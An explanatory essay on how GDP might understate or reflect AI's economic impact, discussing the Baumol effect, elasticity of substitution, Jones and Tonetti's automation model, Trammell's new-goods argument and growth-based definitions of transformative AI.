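Some of AI's most impressive achievements generate almost no sales. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Carollo and colleagues cite the result as an example of AI speeding up research.

About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a theorem that mathematicians had sought for decades, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If each agent had cost $10 an hour to run, the total would have been $8.8 million, or about 0.00003% of annual US GDP. GDP can include that cost as investment in research, but it doesn't measure the value of the theorem itself.

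AI can therefore progress very fast in a field that barely affects GDP. The proof was not a large gain in living standards that GDP missed, since most people's lives were the same a week after it appeared. If engineers eventually use the mathematics to design better aircraft, the benefit will appear in aircraft makers' output, perhaps decades later.

### Hidden, small or late?

The evidence for large hidden gains is still weak. The four-point estimate is an upper bound. Even Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that errors in measuring AI are large enough yet to change headline growth materially, and they accept that AI has improved people's lives only modestly so far. The surplus from chatbots is better evidence of an unmeasured benefit, but it adds only a fraction of a point a year.

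Limited use explains more of the gap between what AI can do and what GDP shows. Carollo and colleagues report that AI is spreading quickly, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Firms that hardly use AI cannot be getting large benefits from it, whether measured or unmeasured. Measured productivity may also be in the early, low part of the J-curve while companies retrain staff and reorganise.

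GDP could quickly start to capture more of AI's growth if AI replaces workers across many jobs. Korinek and McKelvey argue that errors in measuring computers and the internet stayed modest because the gains depended on people's limited time and attention. If AI removed that limit, its services would compete on price with human labor instead of with last year's models. Their price might then fall more slowly, and much more of the growth in AI's capacity would appear in GDP. That depends on how many essential tasks still need people.

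## Can the tasks AI does not improve hold back GDP?

The Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s, explains why rapid progress in one part of an economy can leave overall growth slow. In his best-known example, a string quartet needs as long to play a piece now as it did two centuries ago, while factory workers produce far more per hour. Musicians' pay has to keep up with factory pay, or they would leave for other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts, a growing share of their spending goes to work that has not become more productive, and average growth falls.

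Coey (2025) gives the example of an economy that produces only houses and code. Suppose it has 100 workers, each of whom can build one house or write one program a year, and people want exactly one program for every house. Coding then becomes more productive, but housebuilding does not.

| Programs per coder | Workers building houses | Output of each good | Share of spending on code |
|---|---|---|---|
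| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 67 | 67 | 33% |
| 10 | 91 | 91 | 9% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 1% |

The first tenfold improvement in coding raises output by 82%, and the next raises it by only 9%. No further improvement can raise output above 100 houses and 100 programs. GDP growth approaches zero because extra programs are no use to people without extra houses.

The example is extreme because nobody accepts any amount of code in place of a house, which means the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, is zero. A similar limit exists whenever σ is below one, but that limit may be much higher.

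### What unlimited software would add

In 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI. In their model, output depends on many tasks, and automation moves some of them from people to machines. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below one, every task is essential. They suggest that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

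Economists call such a task a weak link. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. The blog Conversable Economist recounts that the economist Michael Kremer developed a theory of production partly from this example. Office work also has weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but Jones notes that someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

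How much a weak link limits output is easiest to calculate when σ is 0.5. Output Y then depends on the amount of each task, Y₁ to Yₙ, as follows:

1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + … + aₙ/Yₙ

The a's are fixed weights. In a competitive market, each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of total costs. Suppose software tasks make up 2% of costs, AI provides an unlimited amount of them for free, and the labour and equipment used for all other tasks stay the same. The software terms fall to zero, so 1/Y falls by 2%, and output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%.

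For other values of σ below one, each fraction in the equation is raised to the power (1 − σ)/σ. Removing tasks with cost share s still leaves 1 − s of the sum, so

output after ÷ output before = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive this formula. It gives the following results, as multiples of current output:

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
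|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

As σ approaches one, the gain becomes unlimited. Below one, it is finite even though the free tasks are infinitely productive.

The model has only one final good, so low growth in it cannot come from a faulty price index or a shift in spending between products. If GDP rises by 2%, people have 2% more to consume or invest. Of the four explanations of low measured growth, this is the real bottleneck. More nurses and electricians, or machines that could do their work, would raise growth, but better statistics would not.

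Jones's best-known figure depends on a low value of σ. According to Conversable Economist, Jones calculated in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he took to be half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives 19% only if σ is 0.2, which is the value Jones uses, according to the blog Bayesian Investor. If σ were 0.5, GDP would double. Yet in slides from May 2026, Jones stated that unlimited software would make the country 2% richer, which follows only if σ is 0.5. At 0.2, the gain would be 0.5%.

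Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft reaches almost the same figure with different assumptions. It treats cognitive labour as a third of GDP, sets σ at 0.3 and reports a gain of 18% (19% with exact arithmetic). An earlier version, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, put the gain from the same thought experiment at 50% because it set σ at 0.5.

These calculations also leave out what displaced workers do next. Suppose half of all workers lose their cognitive tasks to AI, move to the tasks that still need people and do them equally well. Under the March draft's assumptions, the remaining human tasks would get twice as much labour, and output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. But displaced workers may do their new tasks less well, as a software engineer might when working as an electrician, so the true figure probably lies between 19% and 48%.

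When machines take over some of a job's tasks, workers can also spend more time on the rest of the job, which makes those remaining tasks more valuable, as Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show in *O-Ring Automation*. Radiology fits this pattern. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans.

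### What has automation contributed since 1950?

The formula gives the size of the gain but not how quickly it would arrive. To study the pace, Jones and Tonetti estimated how much of America's work machines had taken over. No statistical agency records this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that an industry had needed throughout the period and that people could in principle do, such as attaching tyres in a car factory. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade.

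By this measure, machines did about 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over roughly 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official figures on output, productivity and the incomes of workers and owners of capital. They also assumed that the tasks machines take over tend to have above-average labour costs. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are easy for machines, and vice versa, as with walking.

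Jones and Tonetti found that replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If a clerk and a machine both process a batch of invoices for $10 on the day of the switch, and the machine then improves by 3.6% a year, it will do the same work for about $5 after 20 years.

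They then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, or about 1.0 of the actual 1.2 percentage points a year. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the economy's tasks, while the other two thirds held output back. The owners of capital would have received almost none of national income, instead of 42%, because machine output would have been so abundant.

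When Jones and Tonetti instead stopped automation in 1987 in individual industries, TFP growth fell by at least half in retailing and software, by 57% in car making, and by only 20% in computer manufacturing.

The 87% figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. In the model, labour's part of productivity growth is 2.3% a year. As machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on fewer of them, and this alone should add 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points. That leaves slightly less than zero for people getting better at their work and all other sources of progress, so improving machines must explain TFP growth. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the extra improvement in machines would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case.

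The result also depends on σ. The lost share of growth is 57% if σ is 0.1 and 134% if σ is 0.5, and the higher figure would mean that TFP had fallen since 1950. The calculation also assumes that engineers would have kept improving the same machines at the same pace, though Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would probably have shifted.

### From slow growth to an explosion

Jones and Tonetti added a feedback loop for their simulations of the future. Output funds research, which improves machines faster than it improves people. The better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research, and output rises again.

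| | AI continues past automation | Machines everywhere improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement beyond people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Result by 2060 | Income 13% above its current trend | Infinite income, if machines can do every task |

Income could not literally become infinite. The result means that growth in the model keeps speeding up without limit. Growth in the second simulation starts at 4.2% a year, so to be on this path, the US economy would already have to be growing at about twice its long-run rate.

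In the first simulation, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Yet the three versions they ran, including one in which the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Over that period, growth depends on how fast machines take over tasks, not on whether they can eventually do all of them.

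Even the slow simulation is close to the threshold for an explosion. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback roughly as

(0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3%

If the value is above one, growth explodes even with a constant population. An automation rate of 1.7% a year gives a value just under one. A rate of 4%, as in computer manufacturing, gives about two. The slow economy would eventually grow by 19% a year, but only after a transition lasting many generations.

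The numbers have changed between versions, as Jones and Tonetti warned they might:

| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Machines' yearly improvement beyond people's, across industries | at least 5 points | at least 3 points |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | essentially all | 87% |
| Extra income by 2060 if AI continues past automation | 19% | 13% |

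Jones and Tonetti cite the same survey of research in both drafts to support their choice of σ, but they cited it for a median estimate of about 0.5 in January and a mean of 0.3 in March. In his slides from May, Jones puts the extra income in 2060 at 15% and growth in the fast case at 13% by 2040. The first simulation has shown slow acceleration in every version so far, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

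### Would slow growth mean that little had changed?

Coey mainly objects to the conclusion, often drawn from the Baumol effect, that AI cannot transform an economy whose growth is slow. Growth can fall to zero after living standards have already risen enormously. Suppose housing starts at 10% of spending instead of half, and σ between houses and code is 0.5. If code becomes unlimited and all the coders switch to building houses, people end up 100 times better off before growth stops.

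But GDP would have reflected that hundredfold rise as it happened, at least if people divide their spending in the same proportions at every income level. Coey accepts this condition in a note. The objection therefore shows that a low growth rate today doesn't mean nothing has changed, but it doesn't show that radical change could leave GDP low throughout, unless spending patterns shift with income or price indexes miss new and better products.

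Coey also points out that σ can change. If AI made everything cheap except one service, inventors would have a strong reason to find a substitute for it. Recordings are already a substitute for the live string quartet, and most people now hear music that way. Substitutes may not meet all demand, since a listener who wants to be in the room with the musicians won't accept a recording. But a forecast that holds σ fixed for 50 years rules out new inventions like recorded music.

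### Is past automation a guide to AI?

A later essay, Coey's (2026) *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti's model more directly. Machines take over tasks slowly in the model because economists fitted it to data from decades when automation was slow. Coey thinks recent AI progress is important new information that such data cannot contain.

The essay suggests several changes to the model. Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task together, but companies would direct research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest. The single stock also prevents AI research from speeding up AI in particular. The model has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies bought more computing. And it assigns each task to either a person or a machine, although a nurse might do a task assigned to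 people faster with an AI assistant.

The point about directing research is weaker than it looks, because enormous wage bills in teaching and nursing have given people a strong incentive to automate those jobs for decades, and the historical data already reflect how little they achieved. Leaving out digital workers is a more serious problem. If companies can copy a worker who does most office jobs, labour in those jobs stops being scarce within a few years, and nothing similar happened between 1950 and 2023.

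Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but disputes the pace, expecting robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still do for several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on. On this view, σ hardly matters, because the remaining weak links would no longer be human labour.

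That conclusion follows if the robots arrive. The evidence that they will is less secure, because it comes mainly from benchmarks of cognitive work, including the research group METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. The essay extends the trend in these results to physical work and argues that ordinary engineering can solve the remaining hardware problems. Data on past automation cannot confirm or refute this forecast about robotics.

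Weak links can also concentrate growth in the later stages of automation instead of preventing it. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the harder it is to replace one task with another, the later the gains from automation arrive, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and machines make another 1% of the economy's original tasks free every year, with inputs elsewhere fixed. Output first doubles after 50 years, an average growth rate of 1.4% a year. It doubles in five years as the free share rises from 90% to 95%, or by about 15% a year, and in one year as the share rises from 98% to 99%.

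The last tasks may take much longer to automate than this example assumes. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy where machines learn to do tasks from data. Even when that economy heads towards full automation, the share of tasks left to people shrinks slowly in the long run, approaching zero without reaching it. Growth can still become explosive in their model once investment in capital responds to automation.

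The later *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets σ at 0.5, so weak links still limit output. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year, reaching a level 32% higher than it would have been without AI. In its modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is only 1.6% higher. Both scenarios use the same σ, but they differ in how much AI can do by then, how widely people use it and how much it saves. The paper attaches no probabilities to them.

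Even in the extreme scenario, faster research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. This is partly because new ideas take time to accumulate and researchers still depend on physical tasks such as running experiments. Korinek and colleagues treat the 0.6% figure as a probable lower bound because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

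### What evidence would settle σ?

Economists have not measured σ across all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti start from the elasticity between capital and labour, and most estimates in the studies they cite are between 0.3 and 0.7. When wages rise, firms use more of what their machines already make and also give machines new tasks. The measured elasticity includes both responses, but σ includes only the first, so σ should be lower.

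They also point to computing, whose share of income has fallen since 2000 even though the amount of computing has grown enormously, as one would expect if σ is below one. Korinek and colleagues are less certain. Their own value of 0.5 ultimately comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates are above one. If σ is above one, no task is essential, so there are no weak links.

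A better test would follow a task whose price suddenly collapses. Suppose coding makes up 10% of a group of firms' costs, AI makes it 90% cheaper and other prices stay the same. The ratio of spending on coding to spending on everything else is then multiplied by 0.1 to the power 1 − σ:

| σ | Coding's share of costs afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 8.1% |
| 1.5 | 26% |

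The outcomes differ enough that even rough data could rule some out. But economists would need to record what firms spend on coding by both people and machines, adjust the price of coding for quality, and follow the same firms for years. Spending on AI alone can mislead. AI's share of US GDP more than doubled in 2025 while the price of an answer fell by 94%, which looks like a σ above one. But much of the increase in share may have come from people and firms using AI for tasks they had done without it before, which raises AI's share whatever σ is.

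The result would also depend on when economists measured σ. A firm may need years to redesign its products around cheap code, so an estimate from the first year would probably be too low for a forecast covering decades. A value measured while people still do many tasks also may not hold when only a few are left, which is when σ matters most. If software becomes free, the gain in GDP is only 1.5 percentage points larger with σ at 0.5 than at 0.2. If 95% of all tasks become free, output roughly doubles with σ at 0.2 and rises twentyfold with σ at 0.5.

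## Could GDP growth stay low even if machines did all the work?

Under full automation, machines can do every productive task that people can, so a shortage of human labour no longer limits output. Most growth models then predict explosive growth, because the machines can also build more machines.

### Robots that build robots

Suppose an economy has 1,000 robots that can make anything, including other robots. In a year, each can build two more robots or consumer goods of the same value. If people put 20% of output into new robots and consume the rest, the economy gains 400 robots in the first year and its output grows by 40%. In the second year it gains 560 robots, and output again grows by 40%. In general,

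growth of output = saving rate × robots that each robot can build per year

The saving rate is the share of output that people invest in new robots. If a tenth of the robots wear out each year, growth falls from 40% to 30%. GDP includes investment in new robots, so it grows as fast as the robot population if the mix of output stays the same.

This growth needs no new technology. If better technology lets each robot build more robots, growth speeds up until robots reproduce as fast as possible. Nobody knows how fast that is, but Trammell points out that octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. If robots could reproduce this fast and the saving rate were 20%, output would grow more than a million times faster than it does today. Trammell considers even this rate a loose lower bound. Octopuses did not evolve to multiply as fast as physically possible, and each egg has to build a whole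 octopus by itself, whereas robots could divide the work along a specialised supply chain.

Octopuses multiplying at that rate would soon run out of food, and robots would eventually run short of energy and raw materials. But Trammell cites an argument by Davidson and a co-author that superintelligent robots would probably reach about that rate before shortages of natural resources stopped them.

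Another argument for explosive growth is that machines could do what people would have done, only faster. If they did everything at 100 times human speed, the inventions of the next thousand years would arrive in ten. Trammell finds this argument powerful but not conclusive. GDP growth would be 100 times faster only if people would otherwise have kept up today's growth rate for a thousand years. Some research also has to happen in sequence. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said that however many engineers a company brings in to improve an assembly line, there is a limit to what they can achieve in five minutes.

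The robot argument also assumes that richer people buy more of the same mix of goods. If they buy a different mix, GDP may grow much more slowly than the number of robots.

### A new good that slows growth

In 2025 Trammell gave an example in which machines do all the work and GDP still ends up growing by only 1.5% a year. It has two goods, and a person's utility, or level of wellbeing, is

utility = ln(x₁) + x₂

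where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each good that the person consumes. An extra unit of good 2 always adds 1 to utility. An extra unit of good 1 adds about 1/x₁, so it matters less the more people already have.

At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows by 2% a year. Once each person has one unit, machines take over all production and good 2 becomes available at the same price. Productivity in both goods then grows by 30% a year for 14 years, which with continuous compounding makes the economy about 67 times as productive (e^(0.3 × 14)). Nobody buys more than one unit of good 1, because spending the same money on good 2 adds more utility. By year 14, each person consumes one unit of good 1 and about 66 units of good 2, and good 1 accounts for 1/67 of spending.

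From then on, productivity in good 1 grows by 100% a year and good 2 stops improving. Each time the price of good 1 halves, people buy twice as much of it, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. Weighting each good's growth by its share gives

GDP growth = (1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) ≈ 1.5% a year

If nobody had invented good 2, GDP would have grown by 30% a year for 14 years and by 100% a year after that. By year 24, the two economies would compare as follows:

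| | Real GDP (year 0 = 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both goods | 77 | 76 |
| Good 1 only | 1.5 million | 14 |

People are much better off in the economy with both goods, although its real GDP is about 19,000 times smaller.

But in this example GDP first grows by 30% a year for 14 years, which would be hard to overlook. The slow growth afterwards also fairly reflects how slowly people's lives improve. Between years 14 and 24, output of good 1 rises about 22,000-fold, but utility rises only from 66 to 76. GDP is misleading here mainly when it is used to compare a future that has good 2 with one that doesn't.

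### Food and string quartets

Trammell and Jones use a similar example with more familiar growth rates. An economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. There is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy either good in a day, so as food becomes plentiful, people spend more of their money on music. When half of spending goes to quartets, GDP grows by 3% a year. When 90% does, GDP grows by 1.4%, and growth eventually approaches 1%.

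People have as much food as they would have had without the quartets, and they also have music. Yet real GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented the quartets, and the gap keeps widening.

The reason is that people have non-homothetic preferences, which means they divide their spending differently as they get richer. With homothetic preferences, someone who prefers one bundle of goods to another would still prefer it if both bundles became 10,000 times larger, but real people may switch. For example, a hungry person would choose a meal over a crumb and one second of music. If both options are multiplied by 10,000, the choice is between 10,000 meals and about 100 meals with nearly three hours of music. Most people would now choose the second option, since nobody can eat 10,000 meals before they spoil.

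This is also why real GDP can depend on the order in which goods grow, as in the earlier example of food and holidays, which economists call path-dependence. Suppose quartets reduce growth from 5% to 3% for 20 years, so that GDP rises by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.7. If the quartets then disappear, people have the same food they would have had without them. But real GDP falls below 1.8 times its starting level instead of rising to 2.7, because the loss of the quartets counts as negative growth.

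In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell imagined two versions of American history that are exactly identical in 1950 and again in 2025. In one, the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Even with perfect data, chain-weighted growth over the period could differ between the two. Trammell therefore doubts that real GDP is a quantity in the way that length or weight is.

### Every good becomes free

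The earlier examples depend on a good whose output grows slowly or not at all. In a 2026 model, Trammell shows that growth can stay constant even if every good eventually becomes unlimited.

The model has an endless series of goods. Each one gets cheaper at an accelerating rate until it is free, slightly later than the one before it. People can get only so much utility from any one good, so they spend their money on goods that are affordable but not yet free, instead of putting it all into the cheapest ones.

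Books work somewhat like this. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, so readers spend their money on new books. Trammell also cites the economist James Bessen, who found that as several major types of goods became more abundant, their share of spending rose and then fell.

In the model, the goods that are growing fastest are either so new that people buy very little of them or so cheap that they cost almost nothing. Suppose one good becomes free each year, and each takes 100 years to get there from its first sale. The model then gives approximately these figures:

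| Years until the good is free | Growth in its quantity per year | Its share of spending | What it adds to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10.5% | 0.38% | 0.04 points |
| 50 | 2.9% | 1.39% | 0.04 points |
| 10 | 4.3% | 0.92% | 0.04 points |
| 1 | 21.7% | 0.18% | 0.04 points |

Every good adds the same amount to GDP growth because its growth rate and its share of spending exactly offset each other. About 100 goods are on sale at any time, so GDP grows by 4% a year. As old goods become free, new ones replace them, so growth stays at that rate.

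Trammell gives the growth rate as 400%, but this is per unit of the model's time, which could be a year or a century. The unit is the time that a good takes to go from first sale to being free, so

annual GDP growth = 400% ÷ years from first sale to free

If this takes 200 years, GDP grows by 2% a year. If AI shortened it to 20 years, GDP would grow by 20% a year. In the model, then, growth need not accelerate just because every good is heading towards unlimited supply, but it would be higher if AI made each good cheap much sooner. Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this model helps explain why growth in the leading economies has been so steady since they stopped turning most of their gains into larger populations.

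### A steady flow of new medicines

In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) also tries to explain steady growth in the past. Most growth models need the quantity, quality or variety of goods to grow exponentially, which usually happens only if past research makes new research easier by exactly the right amount. Horii shows that measured GDP can grow at a constant rate without this exponential growth, as long as new goods keep arriving, each good becomes cheaper relative to newer ones (after adjusting for quality), and people spend little on very old goods.

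In a simple case, one new medicine appears in each period. People buy one unit of each medicine at $2 in its first period and two units at $1 in its second. After that it is free, and they use three units.

| Medicine | Price this period | Units last period | Units this period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | $2 | 0 | 1 |
| One period old | $1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two periods old | free | 2 | 3 |
| Older | free | 3 | 3 |

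At this period's prices, output rises from $1 to $4, or 300%. Growth is the same in each later period, so measured GDP grows exponentially, although the economy gains only one medicine each time and never makes more than three units of any of them. As in Trammell's model, the annual growth rate depends on the length of a period. If a period lasts 50 years, 300% is about 2.8% a year.

In the full model, researchers invent new goods at a constant rate, and producers improve each good with experience. Horii simulated what would happen if researchers permanently became 10% more productive. The number of new goods per year ended up 10% higher, but GDP growth rose only temporarily.

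Growth returns to its old rate because the rate measures new activity relative to existing activity. Suppose an economy introduces 10 new goods a year and has 200 on sale, a ratio of 5%. If it starts introducing 11 a year, the ratio rises to 5.5%. Eventually there are 220 goods on sale, and the ratio is 5% again.

Horii's model is not about AI, but it implies that machines that invented ten times as many products a year would not permanently raise measured growth unless they also made each product improve faster. If new products improved twice as fast, growth would double. In Horii's simulation, the newest goods improve by 4% a year and older ones by less, which makes GDP grow by 2%. Horii notes that the result depends on the model's simple assumptions. More invention would raise long-run growth if it also helped firms improve the goods they already make.

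Welfare grows faster than GDP in this model because GDP leaves out the consumer surplus on the first units of each new good. Horii measures welfare by how much money people today would need, at today's prices, to live as well as people in some future year. With the values in the simulation, no amount of money would let them live as well as people 200 years from now, because they cannot buy things that nobody has invented yet, such as future medicines.

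### Is this only the Baumol effect again?

The string quartet was Baumol's own example. A commenter on Trammell's 2025 post said the new-goods argument is still basically the Baumol effect. The commenter changed the two-good example so that people could have made good 2 all along, but make none at first because they value good 1 more. Once they have enough of good 1, they start to buy good 2, and if its productivity grows slowly, GDP growth falls. This slowdown comes from what people want and requires neither automation nor a new invention, and the commenter saw no particular reason for it to begin just when AI arrives.

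Trammell agreed that the mechanism is the same but thought the difference mattered for forecasts. Predictions of slow growth based on the Baumol effect usually assume that some work can only be done by humans, which someone who expects full automation can deny. That objection doesn't apply to the new-goods argument, because machines may make the slow-growing good too.

Trammell also did not think the timing of the shift to slow-growing goods would be a coincidence. Machines that can do everything would probably change what people produce as well as how fast they produce it, and some of the new goods might never have existed otherwise. At 30% growth, the economy would soon be hundreds of times larger, and the shift could begin at any point in that expansion.

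That last point is a good reason to doubt that explosive growth would last forever, but only weak evidence that it would never start. If the shift could begin at any income from today's level to 700 times that, GDP would probably grow a great deal before it began. For growth to stay near 2% throughout, slow-growing new goods would have to attract most spending almost as soon as machines took over production. Trammell told the commenter that it would be surprising if this effect alone outweighed the boost from automation.

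### Why would new goods improve slowly?

New goods reduce GDP growth only if their output grows more slowly than the average for goods people already buy. Trammell gives two reasons why this might happen.

One reason GDP growth could stay low is that researchers have to divide their time among more goods. Suppose they could raise productivity by 5% a year if they all worked on a single good. If they split evenly across five goods, productivity in each would rise by only 1% a year, and GDP would grow by only 1% too. People might still prefer the greater variety. Some growth models use this to explain why growth has not accelerated even though the number of researchers has risen greatly.

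The other reason is that firms learn by producing. They make only a few units of a new and expensive product, so they gain experience slowly. Trammell added in the Epoch AI interview that some future goods, such as very advanced nanomachines, might require many steps that must be done in sequence, in which case more robots would not help much.

Full automation would weaken the first reason, because it would also multiply the number of researchers. If research effort rose a hundredfold and the number of goods tenfold, each good would get ten times as much research. Improvement would slow only if the number of goods grew faster than research effort. Trammell thinks this is possible but offers no evidence that it would happen.

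History doesn't clearly show that new goods improve slowly, either. The output of computer chips, a recent invention, has grown far faster than that of musical performances, which are ancient. Horii assumes that the newest goods improve fastest, so a shift in spending towards them speeds up growth. In an extension of the model, measured growth rises when old goods go out of fashion sooner. New goods could therefore raise or lower GDP growth, and nobody can yet measure how fast future goods will improve.

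### People who never have enough

Slow growth also requires people to stop wanting more of the things whose production robots can expand quickly. The commenter on the 2025 post doubted that everyone would stop. Some people might want to build computers the size of planets or explore other galaxies, and their demand for energy and materials could keep GDP growing fast until growth reached physical limits such as the speed of light.

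Even a few such people could eventually have a large effect on the economy. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell argued that people who never tire of what machines can provide would save more and end up with most of the wealth. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes that earn 40% a year. One spends most of the return, so their wealth grows by 10% a year, while the other's grows by 30%. After 25 years, the second person owns about 98% of their combined wealth and can largely determine what the economy produces.

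The economist Alex Imas replied to Patel and Trammell that the return on building more machines would fall if most people had all the machine-made goods they wanted. The rich would then have less reason to invest and would consume more. This would slow the concentration of wealth, but might not stop it if some people wanted the machines for their own sake.

Endless ambition would not always raise GDP growth either. Robots could meet the richest people's demand for more energy or computers, but if those people all wanted the same few historic buildings, they would only bid up the price, and the shift in spending would pull growth down.

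Investment also makes low growth less likely. The 2025 example assumes that people consume everything as soon as it is produced, but GDP also includes new robots, factories and power plants. If robot-building made up 20% of GDP and grew by 40% a year, it would add eight percentage points to growth even if consumption did not grow. To add only two points at that growth rate, it would have to shrink to 5% of GDP. That could happen if people saw little use for more robots, or if investment shifted to new kinds of machines that were slow to make. But measured GDP will grow fast if the economy keeps putting much of its output into copying robots.

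### Trammell's odds

Trammell thinks growth could stay low, but he does not expect it to. He thinks machines will probably be able to do everything eventually, and that the octopus comparison then gives a natural central estimate of GDP growing one million to ten million times faster than today. But he is very uncertain. He puts a 50% chance on the peak growth rate being between ten and a trillion times today's rate, and a 25% chance on it being lower, in which case growth could even be slower than it is now.

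Those figures assume that nothing in fixed supply limits growth first. Trammell puts the chance that such a permanent bottleneck would stop GDP growth from rising more than tenfold at about one in three. The bottleneck could be a raw material, natural beaches, historical artefacts, uncrowded roads and flight paths, some aspects of government, or services that people want from another human being. Apart from raw materials and government, these would limit growth only through shifts in spending.

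Trammell expects the human services to matter less than many people think. In the Patel interview, he imagined a medieval Mongolian trying to predict the effects of automation. Considering only the goods of the time, the Mongolian might have expected people to have all the horses, yogurt and tents they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. New goods can therefore prevent one bottleneck even if they create another.

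The overall odds combine the one-in-three chance of a bottleneck with a 25% chance of a low peak in the remaining two thirds of cases:

1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

Trammell therefore gives even odds that growth will peak at more than ten times today's rate. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so his median peak is around 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth. He defines the peak as a rate that lasts long enough for output to grow tenfold, which takes about nine years at 30%. He based these estimates on personal judgement rather than a model, and he describes himself as better at generating insights than at weighing them.

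Outcomes below the median, which together have a 50% probability, range from shrinking output to 29% growth, and Trammell does not say how much of that probability he gives to growth near today's rate. He told Epoch AI that it would be "pretty weird" if new goods indefinitely kept growth as low as it is now. He found it more plausible that they would keep growth fairly modest for a while, even as the world began to look remarkably different.

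## Would GDP growth give early warning of transformative AI?

Many AI forecasters have used economic growth to date AI's most important effects. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to estimate the arrival date of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Annual growth in world output rose about tenfold, from about 0.1% before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, so Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, or by 20% to 30% a year.

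The definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. A system could therefore qualify on the day its developer finishes it, years before anyone has used it enough to change GDP.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a related test of how gradually AI would transform the world. In a "slow takeoff", world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would mean far faster growth than the world has ever seen. In a fast takeoff, growth jumps from roughly its usual rate to 100% a year with little in between.

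Tests like these appealed to people who disagreed about how machine intelligence would develop, because they could agree on what would settle the argument. Funders also had a practical reason to favour them. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* explains that a working estimate of when transformative AI will arrive helps the organisation choose between causes. Christiano also considered output a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. He expected powerful AI to speed up growth some years before extremely powerful AI existed.

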